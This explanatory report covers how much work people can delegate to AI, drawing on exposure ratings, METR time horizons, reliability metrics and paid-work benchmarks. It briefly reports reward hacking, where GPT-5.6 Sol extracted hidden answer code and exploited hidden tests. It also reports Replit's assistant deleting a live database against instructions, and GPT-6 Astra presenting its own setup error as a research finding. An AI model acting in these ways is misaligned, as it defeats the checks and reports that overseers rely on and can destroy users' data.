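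Some occupations' scores changed a lot after the researchers also adjusted the ratings to fit observed use of Anthropic's model Claude. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

The overall level of exposure depends heavily on the researchers' choices. When Mouchel and colleagues removed the background material and the instruction to split up the task from the prompt, the same seven models gave an average score of 0.47. The share of workers in occupations that score above 0.5 was 30% with the longer prompt and 53% with the shorter one. The adjustment to Claude use lowered this share to 23%, compared with 28% on the 2023 ratings.

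The half weight for E2 tasks matters even more. In the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million American workers are above 0.5 if E2 tasks count for nothing, and 74.1 million are if those tasks count in full. The same change would raise the bookkeeping clerk's score from 0.11 to 0.86. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it expresses how much unbuilt software should count today.

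Agreement between exposure measures is weaker evidence when they share a data source. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one rival score, AIOE, which comes from a survey of 2,000 people who judged which of 52 human abilities each kind of AI could be used for. But AIOE and the language-model ratings both rely on O\*NET, so *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) warns against treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

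### Which exposed tasks are worth automating

A firm that could automate a task may still find that people are cheaper. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Their model combines the cost of labour, the accuracy the task demands and the firm's decision whether to adopt, according to a summary for Brookings that some of them co-wrote. Their main result, as quoted in the blog post *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*, is that at the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages that firms pay for vision tasks.

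Whether automation pays depends largely on the size of the workplace. Suppose a vision system costs $60,000 a year to build and run, and replaces a tenth of the working time of inspectors who earn $50,000 a year. It saves $5,000 a year per inspector, so a factory needs more than 12 inspectors to come out ahead. A supplier that sold the same system to a hundred small factories could charge each far less. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expect automation to speed up if costs fall quickly or if firms buy AI as a shared service. Otherwise, they expect a first wave in tasks where automation already pays, followed by a slower phase.

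The 23% figure should not be applied to office work, because a general language model is already a shared service, and a firm can try it on a new kind of task without paying to develop a system. A bookkeeping firm may well spend more on checking the AI's output than on the AI itself. The figure is still useful evidence that technical exposure and economic value can differ widely, and it is the best-known estimate of that difference.

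MIT's *The Iceberg Index* (2025) also counts wages instead of tasks, but leaves out the cost of automation. It weights each skill in an occupation by its importance, its prevalence and how far AI can automate it, then reports the wage value of the part that AI can technically perform. A skill counts as automatable if language models can use existing tools for the relevant tasks. Because the index counts wages, a minor chore counts for less than the main work of a well-paid job. But a tool can fail so often that checking its work takes more time than it saves, so the index measures exposure in dollars without showing how much of the exposed work is worth delegating.

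### How much of the exposed work people give to AI

The Anthropic Economic Index matches samples of people's conversations with Claude to tasks in O\*NET. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition that more than 3,000 distinct work tasks appeared in its chat product, about one in six of the tasks in the database. A task can appear in a sample even if only a handful of people tried it, so Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory set a stricter test. They count a task only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and the 2023 ratings put it in E1 or E2. Mouchel and colleagues report that 7.6% of tasks pass.

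Even so, in about 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of each job's tasks at some point by February 2026, according to Anthropic's March edition.

Exposure far exceeds use even where people use AI most. The 2023 ratings imply that AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic's measure of coverage there was 33% in early 2026. Part of this difference arises because Massenkoff and McCrory give half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. About 30% of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage.

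Obstacles other than ability keep people from using AI for some exposed tasks. The 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no use of Claude for it. They suggest that legal limits, special software and the need for human verification can delay use. The data also cover only Claude, so they would not include a law firm's use of a specialised legal service.

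Anthropic sorts conversations by how people and AI divide the work, because a person may still do most of a task they discuss with Claude. Directive use, the category closest to delegation, means that someone gives Claude a task and gets back a result with hardly any further exchange. It rose from 27% of chat conversations in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Automation, a broader category that also includes conversations in which the user mainly sends back corrections, made up 45% of conversations in November 2025. In February 2026, the share in which people worked alongside Claude had grown slightly.

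Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it. Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation in its September 2025 edition, though the share had dropped sharply by February 2026.

Anthropic (2026, June edition) gives evidence that how much work people hand over depends on the product as well as the task. When people write a blog post with Claude in the chat or office products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built for agents, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. When Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, Claude Code users still left more decisions to the AI. The share of work people hand over could therefore rise quickly even if the models don't improve, as more people switch to tools designed for delegation.

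More experience with Claude does not seem to lead people to delegate more. People who had signed up at least six months earlier used it in directive ways much less often than newer users, and their conversations succeeded more often. They may have chosen harder work that is unwise to hand over quickly, though the difference in success remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task.

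The June edition also includes a survey of about 9,700 users, who estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. These estimates are closer to a measure of delegability than ratings of how much AI could speed up work. They were higher than the observed use of AI in the respondents' occupations and lower than the 2023 exposure ratings. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work, often because they thought AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the context. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The sample leans heavily towards people likely to expect this, since about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

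### The funnel from exposed to handed over

These figures form a rough funnel, although each comes from a different kind of count.

| Stage | Figure | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to a chatbot alone | about 15% | all tasks in O\*NET | Eloundou and colleagues |
| Exposed to AI with added software | 47–56% | all tasks in O\*NET | Eloundou and colleagues |
| Worth automating | 23% | wages paid for vision tasks | Svanberg and colleagues |
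| Used at work, strict count | 7.6% | tasks matched to Claude data | Mouchel and colleagues |
| Handed over whole | 32% | Claude chat conversations, November 2025 | Anthropic |

The product of 50%, 23%, 7.6% and 32%, about 0.3%, is not a meaningful share because the figures measure different things. The 23% concerns wages and images, while the 50% and 7.6% concern tasks and mostly text. The 7.6% is already a share of all tasks, so multiplying it by the share exposed would count the restriction to exposed tasks twice. The 32% is a share of conversations, more than half of which were personal or for coursework in November 2025. The ten most common tasks alone made up 24% of conversations that month.

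Two of the stages can be compared on the same set of tasks. In the test sample that Mouchel and colleagues used, 1,863 tasks counted as exposed under the 2023 ratings, and 257 of those also counted as used at work under the strict count. So Claude had substantial recorded use in about 14% of exposed tasks. The share for AI as a whole is at least that high, since people also use other companies' models. Extending the calculation to delegation would require knowing the share of working time handed over to AI in each task, which none of these sources measures.

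### What exposure can establish about general delegation

The first premise of the delegation argument is that an AI to which people can delegate work in general can do nearly any task a remote worker does. High exposure only weakly supports this, because helping with a task is usually easier than doing all of it. For the same reason, the share of tasks that are exposed should be an upper limit on the share that people can delegate.

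The limit is only approximate, because halving the time is a stricter test than saving any time. With the earlier notation, delegating a whole task halves the expected human time only if

v + (1 − p)h ≤ h/2, or p ≥ 1/2 + v/h.

For the earlier four-hour task with a half-hour check, the AI must succeed at least 62.5% of the time for the task to count as exposed, compared with 12.5% to save any time. If its success rate is between the two, the task is delegable, but a rater could correctly class it as unexposed if there were no better way to use the AI.

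Such exceptions seem to make up little of what people do with AI. Anthropic found that tasks the 2023 ratings classed as unexposed accounted for only 3% of Claude use across four editions of the index. The newer ratings leave more exceptions. Of the tasks that passed the strict count, they classed 12% as unexposed even before the adjustment to Claude use. In most of these cases, according to Mouchel and colleagues, AI could help with paperwork, but something else took up most of the time. For example, a doctor might have AI write up the notes of an examination but still carry out the examination.

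Exposure sets an upper limit on delegability, and that limit is high enough to allow general delegability in the weak sense. The figure of 47% to 56% covers all work, including physical work, whereas the weak sense concerns only computer tasks. In the 2023 ratings, AI had scope to help with 90% of the work in office and administrative occupations. People might be able to delegate most office tasks, or only a few and get help with the rest. To find out which, we need success rates and checking times, preferably for whole assignments.

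AI research could still be one of the exceptions that the weak sense allows, and the 2023 ratings slightly support this. Occupations that depend on programming and writing scored high, while those that depend on science and critical thinking scored low. AI research draws on all four skills. But the low scores reflect what raters thought of the models of early 2023, so they are poor evidence about current AI.

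Exposure ratings compare a worker who has AI with a worker who doesn't, so they provide no evidence on whether AI could work without people. If AI halved the time needed for every bookkeeping task, every task would count as exposed, but a firm would still need half of its clerks' hours. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* notes that Eloundou and colleagues also collected a separate rating, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, of how far a language model could complete each task by itself. That rating comes closer to measuring autonomy, but it relies on GPT-4 rating each task separately.

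## How long a task AI can finish: time horizons and reliability

Exposure ratings are opinions about how much AI could speed up a task. A more direct method is to have agents attempt tasks and record which ones they finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page the group updates as it tests new models, reports the results as time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can finish with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. It measures how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

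### From timed experts to a horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions, such as to train a classifier, and a program that scores the result. The measurement has four steps:

1. Professionals, typically about four per task, do the task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so successful times of two and eight hours count as four.
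2. The agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve of the probability of success against human time, and reads off the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of the data, write it in a form that fits the notation used earlier, with h for the expert's time and p for the agent's probability of success:

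ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ h.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. A more capable agent has a higher α. β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. If H₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any other success rate q is

H_q = H₅₀ × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β).

An AI with a 50% success rate may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. When METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon, it fell between 90 minutes and three hours. On tasks in that range, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

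### A worked example

GPT-5.2, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had time horizons of about 5.9 hours (354 minutes) at 50% success and 66 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is 5.4 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 2.42 doublings. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over those doublings, so β is 1.39/2.42, or about 0.57, and the formula gives the rest of the curve.

| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5.2 |
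|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 hours |
| 80% | 66 minutes |
| 90% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 80 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation that the data cannot confirm. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could change the result. If the scoring program is faulty for one task in a hundred, no agent can get above 99%.

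The number of tasks is also far too small. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, it would have to complete 299 independent tasks without a failure, since 0.99^299 is about 0.05. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks of all lengths. Repeated runs of a task add less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

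The shape of the curve is a further assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic curve a convenient form that doesn't describe how an AI's reasoning breaks down. It also tries an exponential curve, which describes an agent with the same chance of failing in every minute of work. The two curves ranked models almost identically. For GPT-5.2, though, an exponential curve through the 50% horizon would put the 99% horizon at about five minutes, nearly four times the logistic figure, and the 80% horizon at 1.9 hours, which is too long.

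A comparison with a stronger model shows how fragile the 99% figure is. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the chart two weeks after GPT-5.2, at first had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. The same calculation gives it a 99% horizon of nine seconds, one-ninth of GPT-5.2's. The gap probably arises because small errors in the 80% horizon become very large when the curve is extended to 99%, not because the stronger model was worse at very reliable work.

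### Current horizons

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker on the tasks that call for judgement.

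Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both figures from the technology publication The Information and doesn't give the success rate, which is presumably METR's usual 50%. At that rate of doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

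Time horizons used to grow more slowly. In March 2025, METR estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a 3.3-fold increase per year. METR estimates a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from changes to the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both calculations covered mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models, which made the trend steeper. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter still, but the tasks have changed again.

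### Why the gap between horizons is a band

In the earlier four-hour example, delegating the task and checking the result saved time if the agent succeeded more than 12.5% of the time. Skipping the check was worthwhile only if the success rate was above 97.5%.

If the costs of checking and repair grow in proportion to a task's length, GPT-5.2's curve implies that tasks between about four minutes and about 62 hours long are worth delegating, but somebody still has to check the work. The success rate is 97.5% at the lower end of that range and 12.5% at the upper end, which is about 900 times as long. Both ends depend on the logistic curve, and the upper end is about twice as long as the longest task used to fit it, so only the rough size of the ratio is informative.

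A longer horizon doesn't make this band proportionally narrower, because in the formula the ratio between its ends depends only on β. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same β as GPT-5.2, both ends move up nearly sevenfold, to about half an hour and ten working weeks. People could delegate much longer tasks, but the range that needs checking would be just as wide proportionally. If β doubled, so that success fell off twice as sharply with length, the ratio would drop from 900 to 30.

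β seems not to have changed much so far. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each AI its own β, with one that gives all 26 AIs the same β. The shared value predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures. It may have done so partly because separate values pick up noise, so this doesn't prove that all the AIs have the same β. It does suggest that high reliability has been following average success at a roughly constant distance. METR also finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar.

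If that continues, agents will need about ten more doublings, or about three years at the most recent rate, before they can do tasks unchecked that are as long as the ones they can do today with checking.

### Few long tasks, and uncertain human times

Current time horizons fall in the range with the least data. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in early 2026, 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

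*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This is lower than the first estimate because METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting. Cotra doesn't take the specific number literally, but she concluded that her January forecasts were much too conservative. She had expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, which is too low if the November figure of a working week is right.

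The November update should reduce the shortage of long tasks. It can't easily remove the uncertainty about how long those tasks take people, because timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks is slow and expensive.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times would affect the time horizons. METR treats each time as exact and ignores the people who failed. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR counts the task as three hours long. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

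The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor shifts every model's horizon equally, so it doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task difficulty would change it. For example, if METR timed its strongest experts on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

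### When the agent cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has three very different time horizons, depending on how one scores its cheating. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

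| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models. The spread is large because only a few long tasks determine the upper part of the curve, and discarding the cheating runs left several of those tasks with no data.

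The lowest figure is the most useful for delegation, because a person who asks for working software and gets a program that merely passes the tests has to do the work again. It may understate capability, though, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

Cheating also makes checking harder. Automatic tests are likely to catch an ordinary mistake, but a successful exploit passes them by definition, so somebody has to look at how the agent got its result. An agent that worked without people would have nobody to check this. Better agents could therefore have longer time horizons and still need as much supervision as before.

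### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

The time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f, the same for all AIs:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ h).

They fitted the curve to most of the tasks and used it to predict results on the rest. The curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures, as did a more elaborate version that estimates a separate difficulty for each task.

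The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. An AI whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both increases are tenfold.

This mostly affects earlier AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But the flat stretch makes the 99% horizon even less trustworthy, because the extrapolation for GPT-5.2 passes through that range of task lengths. If shortening a task from 30 minutes to two barely makes it easier, the agent's success rate can't rise over that range as the formula assumes.

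The straight line may also not continue past 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. Difficulty might level off again, in which case horizons would shoot up without much improvement in the AI. Or it might rise steeply, and horizons would stall while AI kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting estimated difficulty against human time, and publishing the plots, whenever someone adds longer tasks, so that readers can see which is happening.

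Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time predicted AI success badly on video understanding, and a study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Forecasters who apply a one-week horizon to office work in general are therefore assuming a relationship that researchers have found mainly in software.

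### Clean tasks and newcomers' times

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that affect how much of that work people can delegate. The tasks are self-contained, their instructions specify what counts as success, and a program can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

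In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that 80% time horizons inside OpenAI and Google are tens of times shorter than METR's chart implies. However, he compares them with extrapolations from a different capability index, not with horizons that METR measured.

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know no more about the particular project than a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the code could often finish much sooner.

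If an experienced member of the team could do the four-hour task in one hour, delegating it with a half-hour check would break even at a success rate of 50% instead of 12.5%. An agent with a four-hour horizon would therefore save the newcomer a good deal of time but save the experienced member none, unless the experienced member could also check the result faster.

These differences suggest that METR's horizons are longer than those for everyday work, but they don't by themselves show that progress on everyday work is slower. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, from different starting points. If horizons on messy tasks are a tenth as long and grow at the same rate, they are 3.3 doublings behind, or about a year. If they grow more slowly, the delay increases.

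### Very long projects that are easy to check

Agents do far better on some work than their measured time horizons suggest. They have completed software projects that would take a person months or longer, provided the result was inexpensive and easy to check. For example, an agent rewriting a program in another language can run both versions, write a test for each difference in their behaviour, and keep making changes until every test passes. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a failing test will expose it.

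The tests therefore keep errors from accumulating over a long job. If an agent could notice and repair every kind of mistake, there would be no task length at which it had to fail, so each doubling of its time horizon might be easier than the last. Tests also reduce the time a person spends checking.

One can object that such a project is really many short tasks. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task in METR's suite is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A large team of programmers who each stayed for a few days could probably rewrite a program by fixing one failing test after another. If so, the agent has shown a time horizon of days, even though the work adds up to months.

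The distinction hardly matters to the person delegating, who gets months of work back either way, but it matters more for predicting what else agents can do. An agent that can finish only divisible, testable projects will struggle with a design whose parts all depend on one another, or with research in which each test is an expensive experiment. Even on testable projects, a team of short-term programmers, or of agents, could pass every test and leave behind code that is hard to maintain and full of errors nobody thought to test for.

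### Reliability beyond the average success rate

Two agents with the same success rate can need very different amounts of supervision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using ideas from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses twelve metrics to measure four parts of reliability: consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm a failure causes.

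One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is an agent's success rate on a task over several runs. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both average 50%. The first agent is much easier to use, because a person can learn which tasks to give it. In METR's two-hour range, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, which implies a score of at least two thirds.

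One measure of robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when something changes, for example because a tool times out or a user asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent tested only under ideal conditions may have a shorter time horizon in an ordinary office.

Predictability can reduce checking the most. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, gets 100 wrong, and marks 150 results as doubtful, including 90 of the wrong ones. A person who checks only the doubtful results misses ten errors in the other 850, or 1.2%. That is below the 2.5% limit in the earlier example, which the agent could meet without the warnings only if its success rate rose from 90% to 97.5%. On GPT-5.2's curve, tasks with a 90% success rate are about six times as long as tasks with a 97.5% rate. An agent that could flag its likely errors could therefore do much longer tasks with little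 supervision.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score 0.99 for safety. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They also cite a target in American aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Neither a 50% nor an 80% horizon can show whether an agent meets that standard.

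Across 15 models tested on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. This is compatible with METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, because the 80% horizon still measures average success, but on easier tasks. An agent can improve by that measure without becoming more robust or better at recognising its own failures.

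Some of the lag may also come from how the scores work. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 0 to 50% and then to 100% as it learns, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0 before returning to 1. The predictability score also dips. An agent that succeeds half the time and correctly states 50% confidence gets 0.75, while one that always fails and knows it gets 1. Progress on hard tasks can therefore hold down the reliability score for a while. The drop is partly a real problem for users, however, because somebody has to check every result from an agent that succeeds half the time, whereas users can easily avoid giving an agent a task it always fails.

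## Whole assignments judged by the people who need them

Most of the tasks used to measure time horizons come with a program that scores the result, but paid work seldom does. Instead, a client reviews the work and then pays for it, asks for changes or refuses it. An accepted assignment is finished work that the client or employer who asked for it would accept without changes.

Passing an automatic test doesn't show that the people who need the work would accept it. A program can check that a web shop adds up its prices correctly, but it can't easily check whether customers would trust the shop based on how it looks. Acceptance is also a stricter standard than whether work can be delegated, because delegating work can still save time even if the result needs correcting.

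### Two tests of paid work

GDPval, the OpenAI test that supplied some of the checking times used earlier, uses assignments that experienced professionals based on their own work. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's finished work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already done for pay. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling more than 6,000 hours of professional work. They come from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The mean is about 25 hours because a few projects are very long.

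An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

The same generation of AI scored very differently on the two tests. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval, while the best agent on the RLI completed 2.5% of projects. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons, but GPT-5.2 also completed only 2.5% of projects on the RLI.

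The RLI rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest rate as of July 2026. Fable 5's rate represents 38 of 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 21%.

Some of this rise comes from a better setup. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a desktop computer and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

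### One ring under both rules

One RLI client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval. The client provided a reference photo and a table of specifications, and asked for a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept the work. Under the RLI's rule, the project therefore counts as a failure, just as if the agent had delivered nothing.

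The same files could score higher under GDPval's rule. Suppose ten jewellery designers compare Fable 5's ring with the professional's. Seven notice the prongs and prefer the professional's ring, while three look mainly at the pictures and find the AI's just as good. The AI ties three of the ten comparisons and scores 30%. If every project in a benchmark went this way, the AI would score 30% under GDPval's rule and zero under the RLI's.

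GDPval's rule therefore gives near misses some credit whenever the graders disagree. Comparing the AI's work with a human professional's also sets no minimum standard, so if the professional did a poor job, the AI can win with work that nobody would pay for. The RLI's evaluators, by contrast, have to consider what a client would accept.

Neither score measures how much of the work a person could keep. A designer might fix the prongs in an hour and save a day, or might find the model so badly built that starting again is quicker.

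### Files, briefs and length

Scoring rules alone probably can't explain a gap as large as 70.9% versus 2.5%. File types likely matter a great deal too. Most GDPval deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and slides, which an AI can produce by writing text or code. Many RLI projects need 3D models, animation or edited sound, so the agent has to work in programs designed for human eyes and hands.

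Agents are getting better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If computer use limits agents' scores on the RLI, models released since July should do better than 15.8%.

The completeness of the brief explains less. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third benchmark, and found that the tasks in all three were well defined and fairly self-contained. Some RLI briefs leave a lot to the agent's taste. One project was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The only input file was a recording of the voiceover, so the agent had to invent every image. But a freelancer's brief still gives the agent far more information than a new employee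 usually gets from a manager's request.

RLI projects are also longer than GDPval tasks, which take an expert under seven hours on average, but the RLI results give no sign that length explains the lower scores. Agents' success on software tasks falls as the tasks get longer, whereas on the RLI it was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. The trend is uncertain because each of the three newest models completed only 15 to 38 projects.

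Whether a model can do a task seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. They still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Each benchmark's choice of fields also affects its average. Freelance markets have a lot of design and video work and little payroll. GDPval chooses its sectors by their share of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think a benchmark for the most advanced models should concentrate on fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best model. That makes sense for comparing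 models, but GDPval's choice is better suited to estimating how much of all computer work people can delegate.

### When an AI does the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers adjusted its strictness until its verdicts on four older systems matched the human ones, about 3.3% of which favoured the AI. They then used it to judge work by two models they had not used in this adjustment.

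| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge had recognised every acceptable project, people would have found about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed unacceptable, and about 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it passed.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such mistakes can happen. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that had no surface textures and barely matched the picture. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice these flaws, and that takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack.

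The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could therefore use it to pick the better of two models, but it could be badly wrong about whether either was good enough.

### One employer's own tasks

Clients buy finished projects, but employers also need people who know how the organisation works. Epoch AI tested AI systems on tasks from its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October 2026 that included designing graphics and planning research projects. The graders used the same list of requirements as for a human employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

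Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, but its chart was so crowded that it failed to communicate, while a staff designer made a simple one.

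A more serious failure came in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the report could have believed it.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

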